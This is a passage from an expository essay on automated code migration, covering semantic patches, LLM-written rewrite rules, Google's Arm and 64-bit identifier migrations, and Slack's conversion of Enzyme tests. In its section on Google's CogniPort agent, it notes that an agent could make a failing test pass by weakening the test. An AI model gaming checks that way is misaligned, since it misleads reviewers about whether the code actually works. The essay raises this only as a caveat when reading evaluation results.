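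Even the short `kzalloc` rule can introduce a bug. Suppose a driver sets a field of the new memory to 5 between the two calls. In the original code, `memset` resets the field to 0, but after the rewrite it stays at 5. The rule matches this code because its three dots allow anything between the calls. An author who thinks of this case can exclude it with a `when` condition, which lists code that must not occur between them.

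A semantic patch for LED drivers introduced a mistake of this sort into the kernel. According to Yang and colleagues, it converted seven drivers to a function that cleans up automatically when a device is detached. Four of the seven had registered the LED under a parent device, so the registration could outlast the driver's memory, and the kernel could keep using memory it had already freed. All seven drivers compiled, and the bug stayed in the kernel for more than four years. Such cases seem to be uncommon. Lawall and Muller report a "few" errors after more than 450 semantic patches by Coccinelle's developers, and attribute them to misunderstandings of the kernel's unwritten requirements.

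A rule makes review much shorter. The 309-line `kzalloc` rule replaces 22,789 lines of ordinary patches. Padioleau and colleagues also report that kernel developers who had never seen the rule language were able to read some faulty semantic patches and suggest corrections. If maintainers are slow to accept a change, its author can rerun the rule on the newer code. However, a reviewer who reads only the rule does not see the code it will change, and the LED bug depended on a detail of four particular drivers.

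### Rules written by language models

Writing a semantic patch takes skill, but a language model can now write the patch and a deterministic engine can apply it. *Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms* (Cummins, Seeker and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for this division of work. A model was given a few examples of code before and after a change, wrote a program to make the change, and revised the program based on how it ran. Of 16 such programs for Python code, seven made no wrong edits. The other nine made some, but were still more precise than having the model rewrite the code directly.

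*Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (Allain, Blot and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with GPT-5.4 and two weaker models. Given one human change at a time, each model wrote rules for it in Comby, ast-grep or GritQL, three languages for describing code rewrites. A rule succeeded if applying it to the original code produced the same syntax tree as the human version. The published percentages cover only the rules that ran. If rules that didn't run count as failures, GPT-5.4's results on the two sets of migrations are as follows:

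| Rule language | Python library changes reproduced (of 605) | Java 8 to 11 changes reproduced (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Comby, with similar rules as examples | 41% | 60% |
| Comby, with fixed examples | 42% | 44% |
| ast-grep | 47% | 38% |
| GritQL | 40% | 24% |

These are low scores for a task in which the model had already seen the right answer. The strict requirement of an identical syntax tree explains little of the shortfall. Allain and colleagues examined 36 results that did not match, and only one, a trivial case, meant the same as the human version. The models would probably have done better if they could have run their rules and corrected them.

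To measure reuse, Allain and colleagues took each rule that had reproduced its own example and counted the places it matched in the whole dataset. For one-statement bug fixes in Java, GPT-5.4's median rule matched one place. For Python library changes, the median was between 2 and 12, depending on the rule language. But a match is not necessarily a correct edit. For the Java bug fixes, the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced 793 Comby rules that matched repeatedly, and many were far too general.

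A better test of generalisation is whether a rule based on some drivers works on others. *Guided Generation of Linux Kernel Semantic Patches with Small Local Language Models* (Ahmed, 2026) used the earliest conversions from seven recent kernel migrations as examples, then tested the resulting rules on 122 later conversions in other files. A conversion counted as solved if the rule's output compiled, contained only edits that the human developer had also made, and kept none of the old interface uses that the developer had removed.

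| Author of the semantic patch | Solved (of 122) | Solved, as a share of files changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude agent that could test its rules on the examples | 66 | 70% |
| Spinfer, an older program without a language model | 41 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, with guidance | 35.3 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, prompted directly | 1.0 | not given |

The Claude agent solved just over half of the conversions but completed none of the seven migrations. Its results ranged from 1 of 16 files to 17 of 20. It may have seen some of these migrations in training, whereas the new interfaces appeared only after the small model's training data ended. However, the scoring rejects some correct output, for example when a rule converts a call that the developer converted in a later commit.

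Qwen2.5-Coder is small enough to run on a laptop, and almost all of its success came from the guidance. A script sorted the example edits into variants, and the model wrote one small rule for each. Coccinelle tried each rule on the examples, and the model got up to three rounds of feedback on what it had missed. The script then combined the useful rules and compiled some of the converted examples, rejecting any rule that broke them. Feedback alone did not change the score. Splitting the task into variants raised it from 1 to 18, and further help, such as showing the model the smallest possible version of each edit, raised it to 35.3.

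The compile check removed every output that failed to build, but it could not detect incorrect code that compiled. In one migration, the small model's rule computed the size of a pointer where the driver needed the size of the data it pointed to. Like the LED bug, this error does not stop the code from compiling, and a rule can repeat it in every file it matches.

Free-form editing has trouble with the same kind of work. Yang and colleagues had the model DeepSeek Flash edit drivers directly. Its edits agreed with the developer's version in 41.0% of 134 tasks where the old driver no longer compiled, but in only 3.3% of 182 tasks where it still compiled. The second group was harder in that the model had to work out which interface change applied. Pointing out the old calls raised agreement in that group to 10.4%.

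Letting an AI system write its own rules also weakens the distinction between a tool operation and a free-form edit. GPT-5.4's rules were mostly literal code, with metavariables usually making up only 3% to 13% of the pattern. A rule that fits only one place in a project is a free-form edit in a different notation. It gives the same result on every run, but the reviewer has just as much to read. A tool-only design that allows new rules would need to reject such rules, for instance by requiring each one to work on several files the model had not seen when writing it.

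## Google's move from x86 to Arm processors

Google's servers had long run on x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. Google recently carried out a large migration so that the same programs could also run on Arm processors. In *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025) analysed 38,156 commits from this work. Most commits were small, repetitive edits to build and settings files, often one line long. An automated pipeline produced 83.82% of the commits but only 14.15% of the changed lines.

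Each type of processor has its own instruction set, the basic commands it can carry out, so a program built for x86 will not run directly on Arm. Compilers now translate source code into either instruction set well, and the commits record the other changes the move required. The engineers had expected more trouble from the processors themselves, such as differences in arithmetic, but changes to program code made up only 1% of commits and less than 4% of lines. Ranganathan and Dobson (2025), in *At Google, the future is multiarch*, quote an engineer on the project: "The majority of the difficulty was configs and boring stuff."

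A small team first moved a few of Google's largest programs, such as the database Spanner, by hand, with weekly meetings and careful load tests. The rest consisted of more than 100,000 packages (bundles of programs and data ready to run on a server). Even talking to every team would have taken too much work, so the second phase relied on automation.

### The large-scale change pipeline

Google keeps its code in one shared repository, where any engineer can propose an edit to almost any file. Wright's *Large-Scale Changes* describes how the company makes one change in thousands of places. An engineer writes a short proposal for a group of about a dozen people who oversee such changes. After they approve it, the engineer generates the edits with a program, which can be anything from a shell script to a tool that works on syntax trees. A system called Rosie then splits the edits into small commits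 by project and owner. It runs the tests that depend on each commit's files, finds a reviewer, and submits the commit once it passes the tests and review.

A single "global approver" can review mechanical changes in place of the project owners. This person uses pattern-matching tools to approve the expected edits and reads only the unusual ones. Google's rule of thumb is that learning these tools is worthwhile when a change needs more than 500 edits.

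Christopher and colleagues call these standard large-scale changes "fixed-function pipelines", because they cannot respond to an unexpected error during building, testing or production. In the Arm migration, one of them added this line to projects' settings files:

```
arm_variant_mode = ::blueprint::VariantMode::VARIANT_MODE_RELEASE,
```

The line turns on Arm testing and Arm releases for everything the file defines. Christopher and colleagues counted a commit as automated if Rosie had generated it. This is a good sign that a program made the edit, but it does not show which kind of program, since a syntax-tree tool and a rough text-replacement script would count equally.

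### Many commits, few lines

Christopher and colleagues had 38,156 commits, too many to read by hand, so they sorted them with a version of Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash fine-tuned on the company's internal data. They gave it the messages and edits from 100 commits at a time and asked for 20 categories for each group. The model merged the roughly 8,000 suggestions into 50 categories, which the researchers reduced to 16. The model then assigned each commit to one of the 16 or marked it as uncategorised.

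This sorting affects the breakdown by category but not the overall 83.82%, which comes from Rosie's own commits. Christopher and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. A few wrong labels would hardly affect a category with 32,204 commits but could change the result for one with 12. The following table shows nine of the categories.

| Kind of change | Commits | Commits automated | Lines automated |
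|---|---|---|---|
| Build, packaging and release configuration | 32,204 | 95% | 63% |
| Settings for running tests | 1,303 | 53% | 8% |
| Rollbacks and cleanup | 940 | 58% | 5% |
| Settings for running programs in production | 757 | 1% | 0% |
| Migration tools | 644 | 2% | 1% |
| Test logic and expected results | 276 | 3% | 1% |
| Platform-specific code | 236 | 22% | 28% |
| Assembly code and processor-specific instructions | 74 | 1% | 0% |
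| Memory-ordering fixes | 12 | 0% | 0% |

The gap between commits and lines exists mainly because the automated commits changed an average of about three lines each, while the other commits averaged about 100. Nineteen enormous commits raise the second average. They account for 238,289 lines, or 32.4% of the total, and Christopher and colleagues judged all 19 to be trivial. One deleted a porting tool that nobody needed any more (57,000 lines), and another updated a list of performance tests (23,000 lines).

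These 19 trivial commits account for only part of the gap. Even if the pipeline made none of them, leaving them out would raise its share of the lines only from 14% to 21%. Much of the remaining gap comes from supporting work, such as building migration tools, setting up monitoring and cleaning up afterwards. This work, which includes some of the 19 commits, made up 7% of the commits but 62% of the lines. Many of these lines were never part of the programs Google was moving.

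Neither percentage measures effort. The median memory-ordering commit changed two lines, but such fixes can be very hard to find. *AtoMig* (Beck, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes another large x86 program whose engineers spent several person-years on ordering bugs after moving it to Arm, and still fixed them incorrectly.

### Automated is not the same as automatable

The 83.82% depends heavily on one category. Of the 31,984 commits Rosie generated, about 30,600 were for build, packaging and release configuration. In all the other categories combined, only roughly 1,400 of 5,952 commits (about 23%) were automated. Nearly all of those automated commits were for test settings or rollbacks and cleanup. In the remaining categories, only about 3% of commits were automated. The share for production settings was just 1%, so the pipeline's success did not extend to every kind of configuration.

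These figures show what Google automated, which may be much less than it could have. Memory ordering is the clearest example. Suppose one part of a program writes a message and then sets a flag, while another part running at the same time waits for the flag and then reads the message. An x86 processor makes the two writes visible in that order, but an Arm processor may make the flag visible first, so the second part can read the old message. The usual fix is to add a barrier, which forces the processor to keep the order.

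Google's pipeline made none of the 12 memory-ordering commits, although a fixed tool for such changes, Beck and colleagues' AtoMig, already existed. AtoMig looks for loops in which one part of a program waits for another, then finds other places that use the same memory and makes the compiler add barriers there. It ported several large programs, including the databases MariaDB and PostgreSQL, within minutes and with a slowdown of 1.8%. It also fixed a real ordering bug in MariaDB. AtoMig looks for common patterns and can miss others, so it gives no formal guarantee. Google had little reason to build something similar for 12 commits. It already ran its tests with programs that detect data races, a related kind of timing error, and its engineers had fixed many of these problems before the move to Arm.

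The 83.82% also does not measure the pipeline's coverage, because Google had moved about 30,000 of its more than 100,000 packages at the time of the study. The rest may have been harder or easier to automate. The count also includes rollbacks, so an automated edit that Google later undid with another automated edit adds two commits to the pipeline's total.

### Redesigning the settings to suit the tool

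The one-line edit was possible only because Google had first redesigned the settings that the edit changes. *Taming the Variants* (Henderson, Azad and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier process, in which an engineer had to define a second set of tests for Arm, connect it to the project's release, create a duplicate release and add processor options in several places. This took an expert hours for each project. The settings files are written in a programming language with its own functions and libraries, so a script could not always identify what to edit. About a quarter of the active projects in Google's release system had files complex enough to need manual changes.

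Google changed its testing system to generate the Arm version of each project's tests from the existing x86 definition. Engineers could then turn on Arm releases with a single setting, although the line for it still could not be added mechanically to every file. The number of files people had to edit by hand fell by 55%. Using a simulation based on engineers' estimates of their own time, Henderson and colleagues estimate that the new design reduced the human effort of migration by 95%.

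Google made the files simpler to change instead of extending a tool, so a very simple operation was enough. This is a useful alternative to lengthening the rules, as Coccinelle's developers did to cope with varied driver code. Google could do it because it controlled both the files and the system that read them. An outside company migrating a customer's code would rarely have that option.

Uniform settings also reduced the cost of testing. When engineers wrote their own Arm settings, Google's systems could not determine whether the Arm tests matched the x86 tests. With generated settings they could, so the frequent test runs now cover each test on at least one type of processor instead of always on both. Google runs the skipped tests before release. Henderson and colleagues found that this saved about 25% of the machine cost, but about four more faults a day took over 12 hours to detect.

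The pipeline also depended on engineers' earlier work. A project's tests had to pass on Arm before Google could turn on Arm releases for it. For some packages, almost nothing built until engineers made simple fixes to a few shared libraries, which often unblocked many packages at once. Code changes therefore came relatively early in the migration, and the many one-line commits came later. Without the relatively few free-form edits, the pipeline could have made far fewer of its own. The 83.82% therefore probably overestimates how much of this migration an AI system limited to fixed operations could have completed.

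### Health checks and owners' refusals

A program could pass its tests and still run poorly on Arm servers, so Google built the Continuous Health Monitoring Platform (CHAMP) to check automatically how programs ran there. CHAMP moves a program to Arm gradually and compares the health of the Arm copies with that of the copies still running on x86. If the Arm copies crash or return many more errors, CHAMP withdraws the program from Arm, files a bug with its owners and tries again after 30 days.

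Christopher and colleagues measured the effect of automated changes on programs that use one standardised release system. The changes raised the share qualified for Arm from 4.8% to 59.6%. Google rolled back 1.8% of the programs in early testing, 1% after it fixed some bugs, and less than 0.8% in the final phase. Rollback rates may be higher for other programs. According to Henderson and colleagues, projects on Google's managed release platform are easier to change mechanically than those with hand-written release settings.

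CHAMP's checks are suited to catching faults that cause crashes, errors or slow performance. A program that runs smoothly but produces slightly different results could pass them. This is a risk in the migration because x86 and Arm handle one high-precision number format differently, and Google had to replace that format in some programs.

At first, project owners could refuse the change. After about 300 packages, 5% of owners had refused, but the rate fell to 0.6% over roughly the next 600. Christopher and colleagues attribute the fall to better choice of programs, growing trust in the automation, and messages that answered likely objections in advance. In the final phase, Google approved the commits centrally, so there were no refusals.

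A drop in refusals is weak evidence that the edits were improving. Wright reports that owners often review large automated changes only cursorily because they trust the engineers who make them. A cursory review may be reasonable for a one-line edit that is identical everywhere and whose effects CHAMP can check, but it is much less so for an agent's free-form edits.

### An agent for failed builds and tests

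To deal with errors that the fixed pipeline could not handle, Google built a coding agent called CogniPort. It starts work when a program fails to build for Arm or a test fails. CogniPort consists of three nested loops:

- The outer loop checks the state of the code and decides whether to call the build fixer or the test fixer.
- The build fixer tries to build the program, reads the errors and edits files until the build succeeds.
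- The test fixer runs a test and edits files until it passes. It can call the build fixer if its edits break the build.

One of CogniPort's tools automatically repairs errors in build files, so the agent does not rely only on free-form edits. Either of CogniPort's two fixers can give up or stop when it reaches a step limit.

Christopher and colleagues tested CogniPort by undoing past commits and checking whether it could repair the resulting failures. They used only the 245 commits that they could undo cleanly and that had a build or test to check. CogniPort succeeded on 30% of them. It did best on test fixes, platform-specific code and differences in how the processors represent data. It did worst on memory ordering, test settings and performance, although there were very few examples of these.

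Christopher and colleagues describe the results as "directional". The tests might have missed some wrong repairs. Later commits might have made a problem easier to solve, and undoing one commit from a larger fix might have made the cause easier to find. The researchers checked some of the outputs and found no sign that the model was reproducing fixes from its training data. For test fixes, where the original repair changed the test itself, a pass is poor evidence that the agent's repair is right, because the agent could have made the test pass by weakening it.

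Newer models do much better. In a December 2026 update, Ranganathan and Dobson report a success rate of 73.5% using Gemini 3.1 Pro with a fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash. They do not say whether the test still uses the same 245 commits, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the models.

About 1,200 commits in the code and test categories did not come from the pipeline. If CogniPort had made 73.5% of them, the automated share of all commits would have risen by only about two percentage points. The agent's value could still be much greater, because a single repair to a shared library can let many other packages build.

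### Work that still needs people

To find out which tasks remained hard, Christopher and colleagues asked their language model to rate up to 50 commits in each category by how hard they would be to automate, from trivial to probably unsolvable. They read through the results but do not regard them as conclusive. Most of the hard cases were in code and tests. Writing fast code for a processor's vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once, involves searching many possible designs, and passing a test does not show that the code is fast. Other performance work requires an agent to run realistic workloads and measure the results.

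Some repairs needed knowledge that was not in the code. Engineers had to work around a bug in the Arm compiler and deal with a hash function that behaved differently on the two processors. The move also exposed old bugs unrelated to Arm that had never been triggered on x86. Christopher and colleagues think that an agent that can search documentation and the web might do better on such cases.

For other tasks, the researchers could not tell whether AI could take over or whether people were essential. Much of the work on migration tools responded to requests from the engineers using them, and documentation needed knowledge from outside the code. However, the researchers say AI should not change the settings that depend on when new machines are installed in data centres. Improvements to Google's server management systems are gradually making those manual changes unnecessary.

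By December 2026, Google had moved about 60,000 packages to Arm, twice as many as it had by October 2025. Ranganathan and Dobson put these packages' share of Google's server computing at around 75%. Christopher and colleagues found that Google could use its Arm machines effectively without porting every program, so it may never need to move all the remaining packages.

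## Google's move from 32-bit to 64-bit identifiers

Google Ads gives each user, merchant and campaign a numeric identifier. Its programs originally stored these identifiers as 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and Google expected to run out of them sooner than planned. If a program counts past the limit, the identifiers can wrap round to negative numbers and cause an outage. The remedy is to store the identifiers in 64 bits.

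Moving a single identifier from 32 to 64 bits by hand took developers about two years, according to *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025). In the shared definition of the data, the change only replaces `int32` with `int64`, which looks even simpler than the settings line that turned on Arm releases. Most of the difficulty lay in finding the other code that had to change with the definition.

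### Why a search by type fails

Fixed tools can change a type across a very large codebase if the old type has a distinctive name. In *Type Migration in Ultra-Large-Scale Codebases*, Ketkar, Mesbah and colleagues ran such a tool on Google's 300 million lines of Java and on seven open-source projects. It collects all the code that mentions the old type, for example `Function<Double, Double>`, links the pieces that depend on one another, and rewrites those that can change safely. Of its 130 patches, 126 compiled and passed their tests.

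The Google Ads identifiers often had no distinctive type that a tool could search for. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) explains that the code often declared them as `int32_t` in C++ or `Integer` in Java, which programmers also use for other whole numbers. The identifiers appeared in tens of thousands of places across thousands of files.

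Suppose a courier firm describes each parcel with two 32-bit fields, `parcel_id` and `weight_grams`. These lines come from three of its files:

```java
// Dispatch.java
int id = parcel.getParcelId();
int weight = parcel.getWeightGrams();
printBarcode(String.valueOf(id));

// Scanner.java
int scanned = Integer.parseInt(barcode);

// DispatchTest.java
Parcel.newBuilder().setParcelId(7);
```

When the firm widens `parcel_id` to 64 bits, the compiler rejects the line that declares `id`, because an `int` cannot hold a 64-bit value. Changing `int` to `long` fixes the error. The weight on the next line is also an `int` but should stay one.

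`Scanner.java` still compiles, and it works until the firm ships parcel number 2,147,483,648, when `parseInt` fails. No reference in the code connects `scanned` to `parcel_id`, because the number travels between the two files as a printed barcode. The test also compiles, but the number it uses, 7, is too small to reveal the problem. A careful developer would replace it with a number too large for 32 bits.

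Searching for names helps only a little. In the two-year migration, developers searched the code for the names of the functions that read and set the identifier. In the courier's code, that search would find `getParcelId` but miss the scanner. Like other text searches, it could also return unrelated names.

### From a named identifier to a reviewed change

Ziftci and colleagues built a system that runs every night until it finds no more places to change. It mixes fixed steps with free-form ones:

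| Step | Who or what does it | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Name the identifier | Engineer | Human judgement |
| Find references to it | Code index | Deterministic |
| Sort the references | Fixed rules, then developers for unclear cases | Deterministic, then human judgement |
| Edit the files | Language model | Free-form |
| Check the edits | Parser, compiler and tests, plus one question to the model | Mostly deterministic |
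| Correct and approve | Developers and code owners | Free-form edits and human judgement |

The index, called Kythe, records which pieces of Google's code refer to which others. The system collects direct references to the identifier, such as a call to `getParcelId`, then references to those, and so on up to five steps away. The resulting list is deliberately too broad, but it can still miss places more than five steps away, or places that no chain of references reaches, like the courier's scanner.

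Fixed rules then sort the list. A test that sets the identifier to 7 certainly needs an update, because 7 fits in 32 bits. A line that only declares a class or method is irrelevant. Other lines that use the identifier go to the model as probably relevant. Developers review the rest and record their decisions, which the system applies on its next run.

The model is a version of Gemini that Google trained further on its own code. It receives a whole file, some suggested line numbers and a short instruction in English to widen the identifier and use large values in the tests. It can edit any line in the file. The system makes three attempts per file and picks one of the successful ones at random.

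The system starts with the checks that need the least computation. It discards an edit that changes only the spacing, does not parse, or leaves the syntax tree as it was. It then prompts the model to classify the remaining edits as necessary or unnecessary, and discards the unnecessary ones. Finally, it builds the code and runs the tests. If a file fails any check, a developer has to change it by hand. Developers read and correct the files that pass, then send them to the code's owners for approval.

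Asking the model to judge an edit is a modest risk here, because its answer can only remove edits. A mistaken "no" takes up some of a developer's time. In *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter design at the financial data company, where a model never checks the results. They had also tried using a model to sort the code packages awaiting migration, but stopped partly because it could put the same package in different groups on different runs.

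### How much the model wrote

Over twelve months, three developers used Google's system to widen 39 identifiers, in 595 code changes.

| Who wrote the change | Code changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 214 | 35.97% |
| Model, then a developer | 229 | 38.48% |
| Developer only | 152 | 25.55% |

Ziftci and colleagues report that the model generated 74.45% of the code changes. This includes 229 changes that developers later edited, so only 36% of all the code changes were generated by the model and needed no human editing.

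The 595 changes contained 93,574 single-character edits (insertions, deletions or replacements), of which the model made 69.46%. If a developer undid something the model had written, it counted as an edit by each of them, so some of the model's edits never reached the finished code.

Three of the 39 identifiers account for two-thirds of all these edits, so the total mainly reflects how the system did on those three. Another identifier needed only 4,594 characters of edits, spread over 350 files, or about 13 characters per file. In a case like that, a developer would spend much less time typing than finding and checking the files.

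The developers estimated that the system halved the total time a migration took, compared with their earlier manual work. Nobody timed either process, and the same developers had helped shape the system with their feedback. The estimate also covers the whole system, and the manual work had relied on text searches, so some of the saving may come from the code index rather than the model.

### The earlier figure of 80%

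In *Accelerating code migrations with AI*, Nikolov and Taneja (2024) had reported a higher figure for the same kind of migration, with AI writing 80% of the code modifications that reached Google's repository. Nikolov and colleagues repeat the figure and explain that it comes from comparing, character by character, the model's first version of each change with the version developers submitted.

This method seems to cover only changes the model started. The 69.46% is calculated from a total that also includes the 152 changes developers wrote alone, which lowers the model's share. The two accounts may also cover different identifiers, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the system got worse.

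Nikolov and Taneja also report that, on average, more than 75% of the characters the model generated in this and other migrations reached the repository. That figure measures how much of the model's output people kept, and it would be just as high if the model had attempted only the easy files. The 36% of code changes that no developer had to edit is probably the most useful number to compare with a fixed tool's coverage.

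### Work left to developers

Some of the manual work came from the model's limits at the time. It sometimes only reformatted the code or added comments, could not process some long files, and had been trained on little code in Dart, one of Google's programming languages. Newer models can process much longer files, so file length, at least, should now be less of a problem.

People had to do other work for reasons that had little to do with the model's ability. If a project's tests were already failing, no change to the project could pass the checks until its owners fixed the tests. Some tests compared a program's output with a saved copy, which developers had to regenerate using special tools that the system could not run. A present-day coding agent could probably run these tools.

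Nikolov and colleagues also found that in most cases developers had to revert at least some of the model's changes because they were wrong or unnecessary. Compiling the code and running the tests may not expose an unnecessary edit, because the edit can be good code in a place that should have stayed as it was.

The 595 changes from the three developers went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams for approval. For the two largest identifiers, the code's owners also had to release the changes gradually and watch for faults, and the system did not help them do this. Bloomberg's experience suggests that review can limit a migration even when generating the edits is easy. Its project owners accepted 729 of 2,333 proposed changes, and 1,375 were still undecided after at least two months. Those migrations had no deadline, which probably made them simple to put off.

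### Locating a change and making it

A fixed tool can be very good at writing the new code for a change when a person has done enough of the work of finding where the change is needed. *IntelliTC* (Smirnov, Ketkar and colleagues, 2021) describes an add-on for IntelliJ IDEA that reproduced 3,060 type changes from the history of Java projects with 99.2% accuracy. To use it directly, a developer selects the variable or method to change and a rule for converting the old type to the new one. The add-on then follows the types to find dependent code.

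An operation that turns `int` into `long` would be at least as easy to build. It could trace `id` through the courier's code, but it could not detect that `scanned` holds a parcel number or that the test needs a larger value. Adding the operation to Google's tools would have saved developers some typing, but they would still have had to do much the same search.

Ziftci and colleagues considered improving the search with data-flow analysis, which traces how values move through a program. They judged that it would take too much work to build and maintain for code that thousands of developers had written in different styles, but they did not test it against their own system.

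Another Google project shows that fixed tools can sometimes infer what a plain number means. Wright's *Incremental Type Migration Using Type Algebra* describes tools that replaced ordinary numbers with dedicated types for times and durations in 250 million lines of C++. The tools started from a few places that people had marked and inferred other types from the operations in the code. For example, a number that the program compares with a duration must also be a duration. The tools made more than 20,000 changes. Wright chose not to rely on names such as `deadline_sec`, which could describe either a moment or a length of time, because one wrong guess would spread through the code.

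Identifiers offer fewer clues of this kind because programs rarely do arithmetic with them. But programs do copy and compare them, so a similar tool might have found some of the places that Google's developers had to judge for themselves, though it could not have traced an identifier through a barcode.

In some migrations, making the change is harder than finding where to make it. Nikolov and colleagues also used the model to move 5,359 test files from version 3 to version 4 of JUnit, a Java testing library. They had a complete list of the files from the start, but the old tests contained too many special cases for fixed rules to be practical. About 87% of the code the model generated entered the repository unchanged.

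Language models also often miss places that need changing. *What a diff makes* (Rosenfeld, Kerr and Lundin, 2025) separately measured how well a system located and wrote the changes needed to update a disease simulation program to a new version of a library. The system located 65% of the required changes in one run and 80% over several runs, and it wrote 47% perfectly. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 170 large refactorings. The agents often edited the central files correctly but left other callers, configuration files and tests unchanged. The best agent, running GPT-5.2, completed 41.2% of the tasks. Newer models have overtaken it, but *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) found that even agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 missed files that needed changes.

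Google still uses fixed analysis for part of the search. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) describes a newer multi-agent system that moves machine-learning models from one programming framework to another. The system uses compiler-based analysis to map the dependencies in the code before an agent writes anything.

An AI system can locate changes without being allowed to edit code freely. It could read the courier's code, recognise `scanned` as a parcel number, and use a fixed tool to change the variable's type and replace `parseInt` with `parseLong`. Google's model, by contrast, located some changes while it edited. In one example from Nikolov and Taneja, the instruction covered only a class's constructor, the code that sets up a new object, but the model also corrected a field and a loop elsewhere in the class. A system limited to fixed tools would have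 to find such places before requesting each edit. Ziftci and colleagues do not break down the 93,574 edits by kind, so their results do not show how many of them a small set of operations could have made.

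## Converting web interface tests at Slack, Airbnb and Asana

Google's 32-bit identifiers were hard to find but mostly easy to change. When Slack, Airbnb and Asana replaced Enzyme, an outdated library for testing web pages, a text search could find most of the files that used it, but a fixed tool often could not produce the replacement code. At Slack, one such tool, a codemod, converted 45% of the code in a set of evaluation files on its own. A language model working from the codemod's output raised the figure to about 80%.

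The tests check pages built with React, a JavaScript library for assembling pages from components such as buttons and forms. They were written with Enzyme, a testing library that does not support React 18, so a company that wanted to upgrade React had to convert its tests to another library. All three chose React Testing Library.

### Internals and displayed pages

Enzyme lets a test inspect a component's internals, such as the values it stores. The newer React Testing Library deliberately limits tests to what a user could see or do on the page, so many Enzyme features have no counterpart in it. Dodds, the library's author, argues in *Testing Implementation Details* that tests of a component's internals can fail after a harmless refactoring and can pass when the application is broken.

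Some tests still convert directly. Testing Library's *Migrate from Enzyme* gives the example of a `Welcome` component that greets a user by name. This is a simplified version of the Enzyme test:

```jsx
const page = shallow(<Welcome name="Ada" />)
expect(page.find('h1').text()).toEqual('Hello, Ada')
```

And this is the same test in React Testing Library:

```jsx
render(<Welcome name="Ada" />)
expect(screen.getByRole('heading')).toHaveTextContent('Hello, Ada')
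```

A codemod could make this change with a simple rule, because an `h1` element is normally a heading and the expected text stays the same.

GitHub's *react18-enzyme-to-rtl*, a set of instructions for coding agents, includes a harder case, in which a test checks a number that the component stores:

```jsx
// Enzyme
expect(wrapper.state('count')).toBe(3)

// React Testing Library
expect(screen.getByText('Count: 3')).toBeInTheDocument()
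```

The text "Count: 3" appears nowhere in the Enzyme test. Writing the new line requires knowing that the page displays the number this way and not as, say, "3 items". If the page never displays the number, the old check has no equivalent.

### Slack's codemod and its comments

Slack had more than 15,000 Enzyme tests and estimated that converting them by hand could take over 10,000 hours. According to Slack's *Balancing Old Tricks with New Feats*, the tests used 65 Enzyme methods, some much harder to convert than others. The `update` method, used 2,147 times, refreshes Enzyme's copy of the page and isn't needed in React Testing Library. The `instance` method, used 1,549 times, gives access to a component's internals, so tests that rely on it need rethinking.

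The most common method was `find`, with 13,244 uses. It can search for an element in several ways, and the right replacement depends on the page. If the element has an accessibility role, such as "button", the new test should use that role. Otherwise it may have to use a label that programmers added for testing. Slack's codemod read only the test file, so it could not determine which replacement was right.

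Slack required every rule in the codemod to be correct every time. Its engineers wrote rules for ten methods and some other common patterns, but each new rule seemed harder than the last. When the codemod could not convert a line, it inserted a comment with a suggestion and a link to documentation. This version produced the 45% result, and Slack gave it to developers to run on each file before finishing the conversion by hand.

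Slack also tried a language model without the codemod. The model, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, converted between 40% and 60%, depending largely on how complex the task was. Slack then combined the two:

1. The codemod converts what it can and writes a comment at each place it cannot.
2. A script runs the original Enzyme tests and saves the page that each one produces.
3. The model receives the original test file, the partly converted file with its comments, and the saved pages. It returns a complete file.
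4. The system runs the new tests. If any fail, it can send the errors to the model for another attempt.

Slack's *Enzyme to RTL codemod*, the documentation for the tool's later public release, puts the benefit of the extra attempt at 5–20%.

Partly converting the code and marking the rest with comments leaves the model less code to write and shows it where work remains. Slack found that this greatly reduced nonsensical output. Slack does not report separate results for the comments and the saved pages, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each.

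The model returns the whole file, so it can change lines outside the marked places, including lines that the codemod had already converted correctly. A reviewer who wanted to rely on the codemod's conversions would have to run the codemod again and compare its output with the finished file.

A better fixed tool might also have done some of the remaining work. A program had already saved the displayed pages, and another could check whether a button on one of them has an accessibility role. The counter is harder. A program could search the page for the number 3, but if the page also showed a 3 for unread messages, the program could not determine which 3 was the count.

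### Why 80% became 22%

Slack's 80% comes from a small evaluation by hand, and its results in everyday use were much lower.

| Slack's figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 80% converted | Share of the content of nine test files that Slack judged correct |
| 22% passing | About 500 of 2,300 test cases, in 338 files, that ran and passed |
| 64% adoption | Share of all converted files on which developers had run the tool |
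| 22% time saved | An estimate based on the passing test cases |

The nine files ranged from easy to complex. Slack compared the model's versions with developers' versions on points such as imports and the checks in each test. One wrong line is usually enough to make a test fail, so mostly correct code can still leave few working tests, as with multi-step migrations. The two results are therefore compatible, although the larger set of files may also have been harder.

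A faulty import or piece of setup code can also stop every test in a file from running. ZenML's *AI-Powered Hybrid Approach for Large-Scale Test Migration*, a summary of Slack's project, reports that 16% of the 338 files were fully converted and 24% were partly converted. Apparently no tests passed in the other 60%. Some of those files may have needed only a small repair, so the 22% probably understates how useful the output was to developers.

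The time saving is less certain than it looks, because Slack seems to have treated the share of tests that passed as the share of time saved. ZenML reports a saving of 45 minutes per passing test, but Slack's original estimate implies that converting a test by hand takes only about 40 minutes. The calculation therefore leaves out the time people spent checking the model's work before it entered Slack's main codebase.

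None of these figures shows how many of the 15,000 tests the system converted. The headline of InfoQ's *Slack Combines ASTs with Large Language Models* (2024) applies the 80% to all 15,000, but Slack's own results do not support that.

### Airbnb's retries

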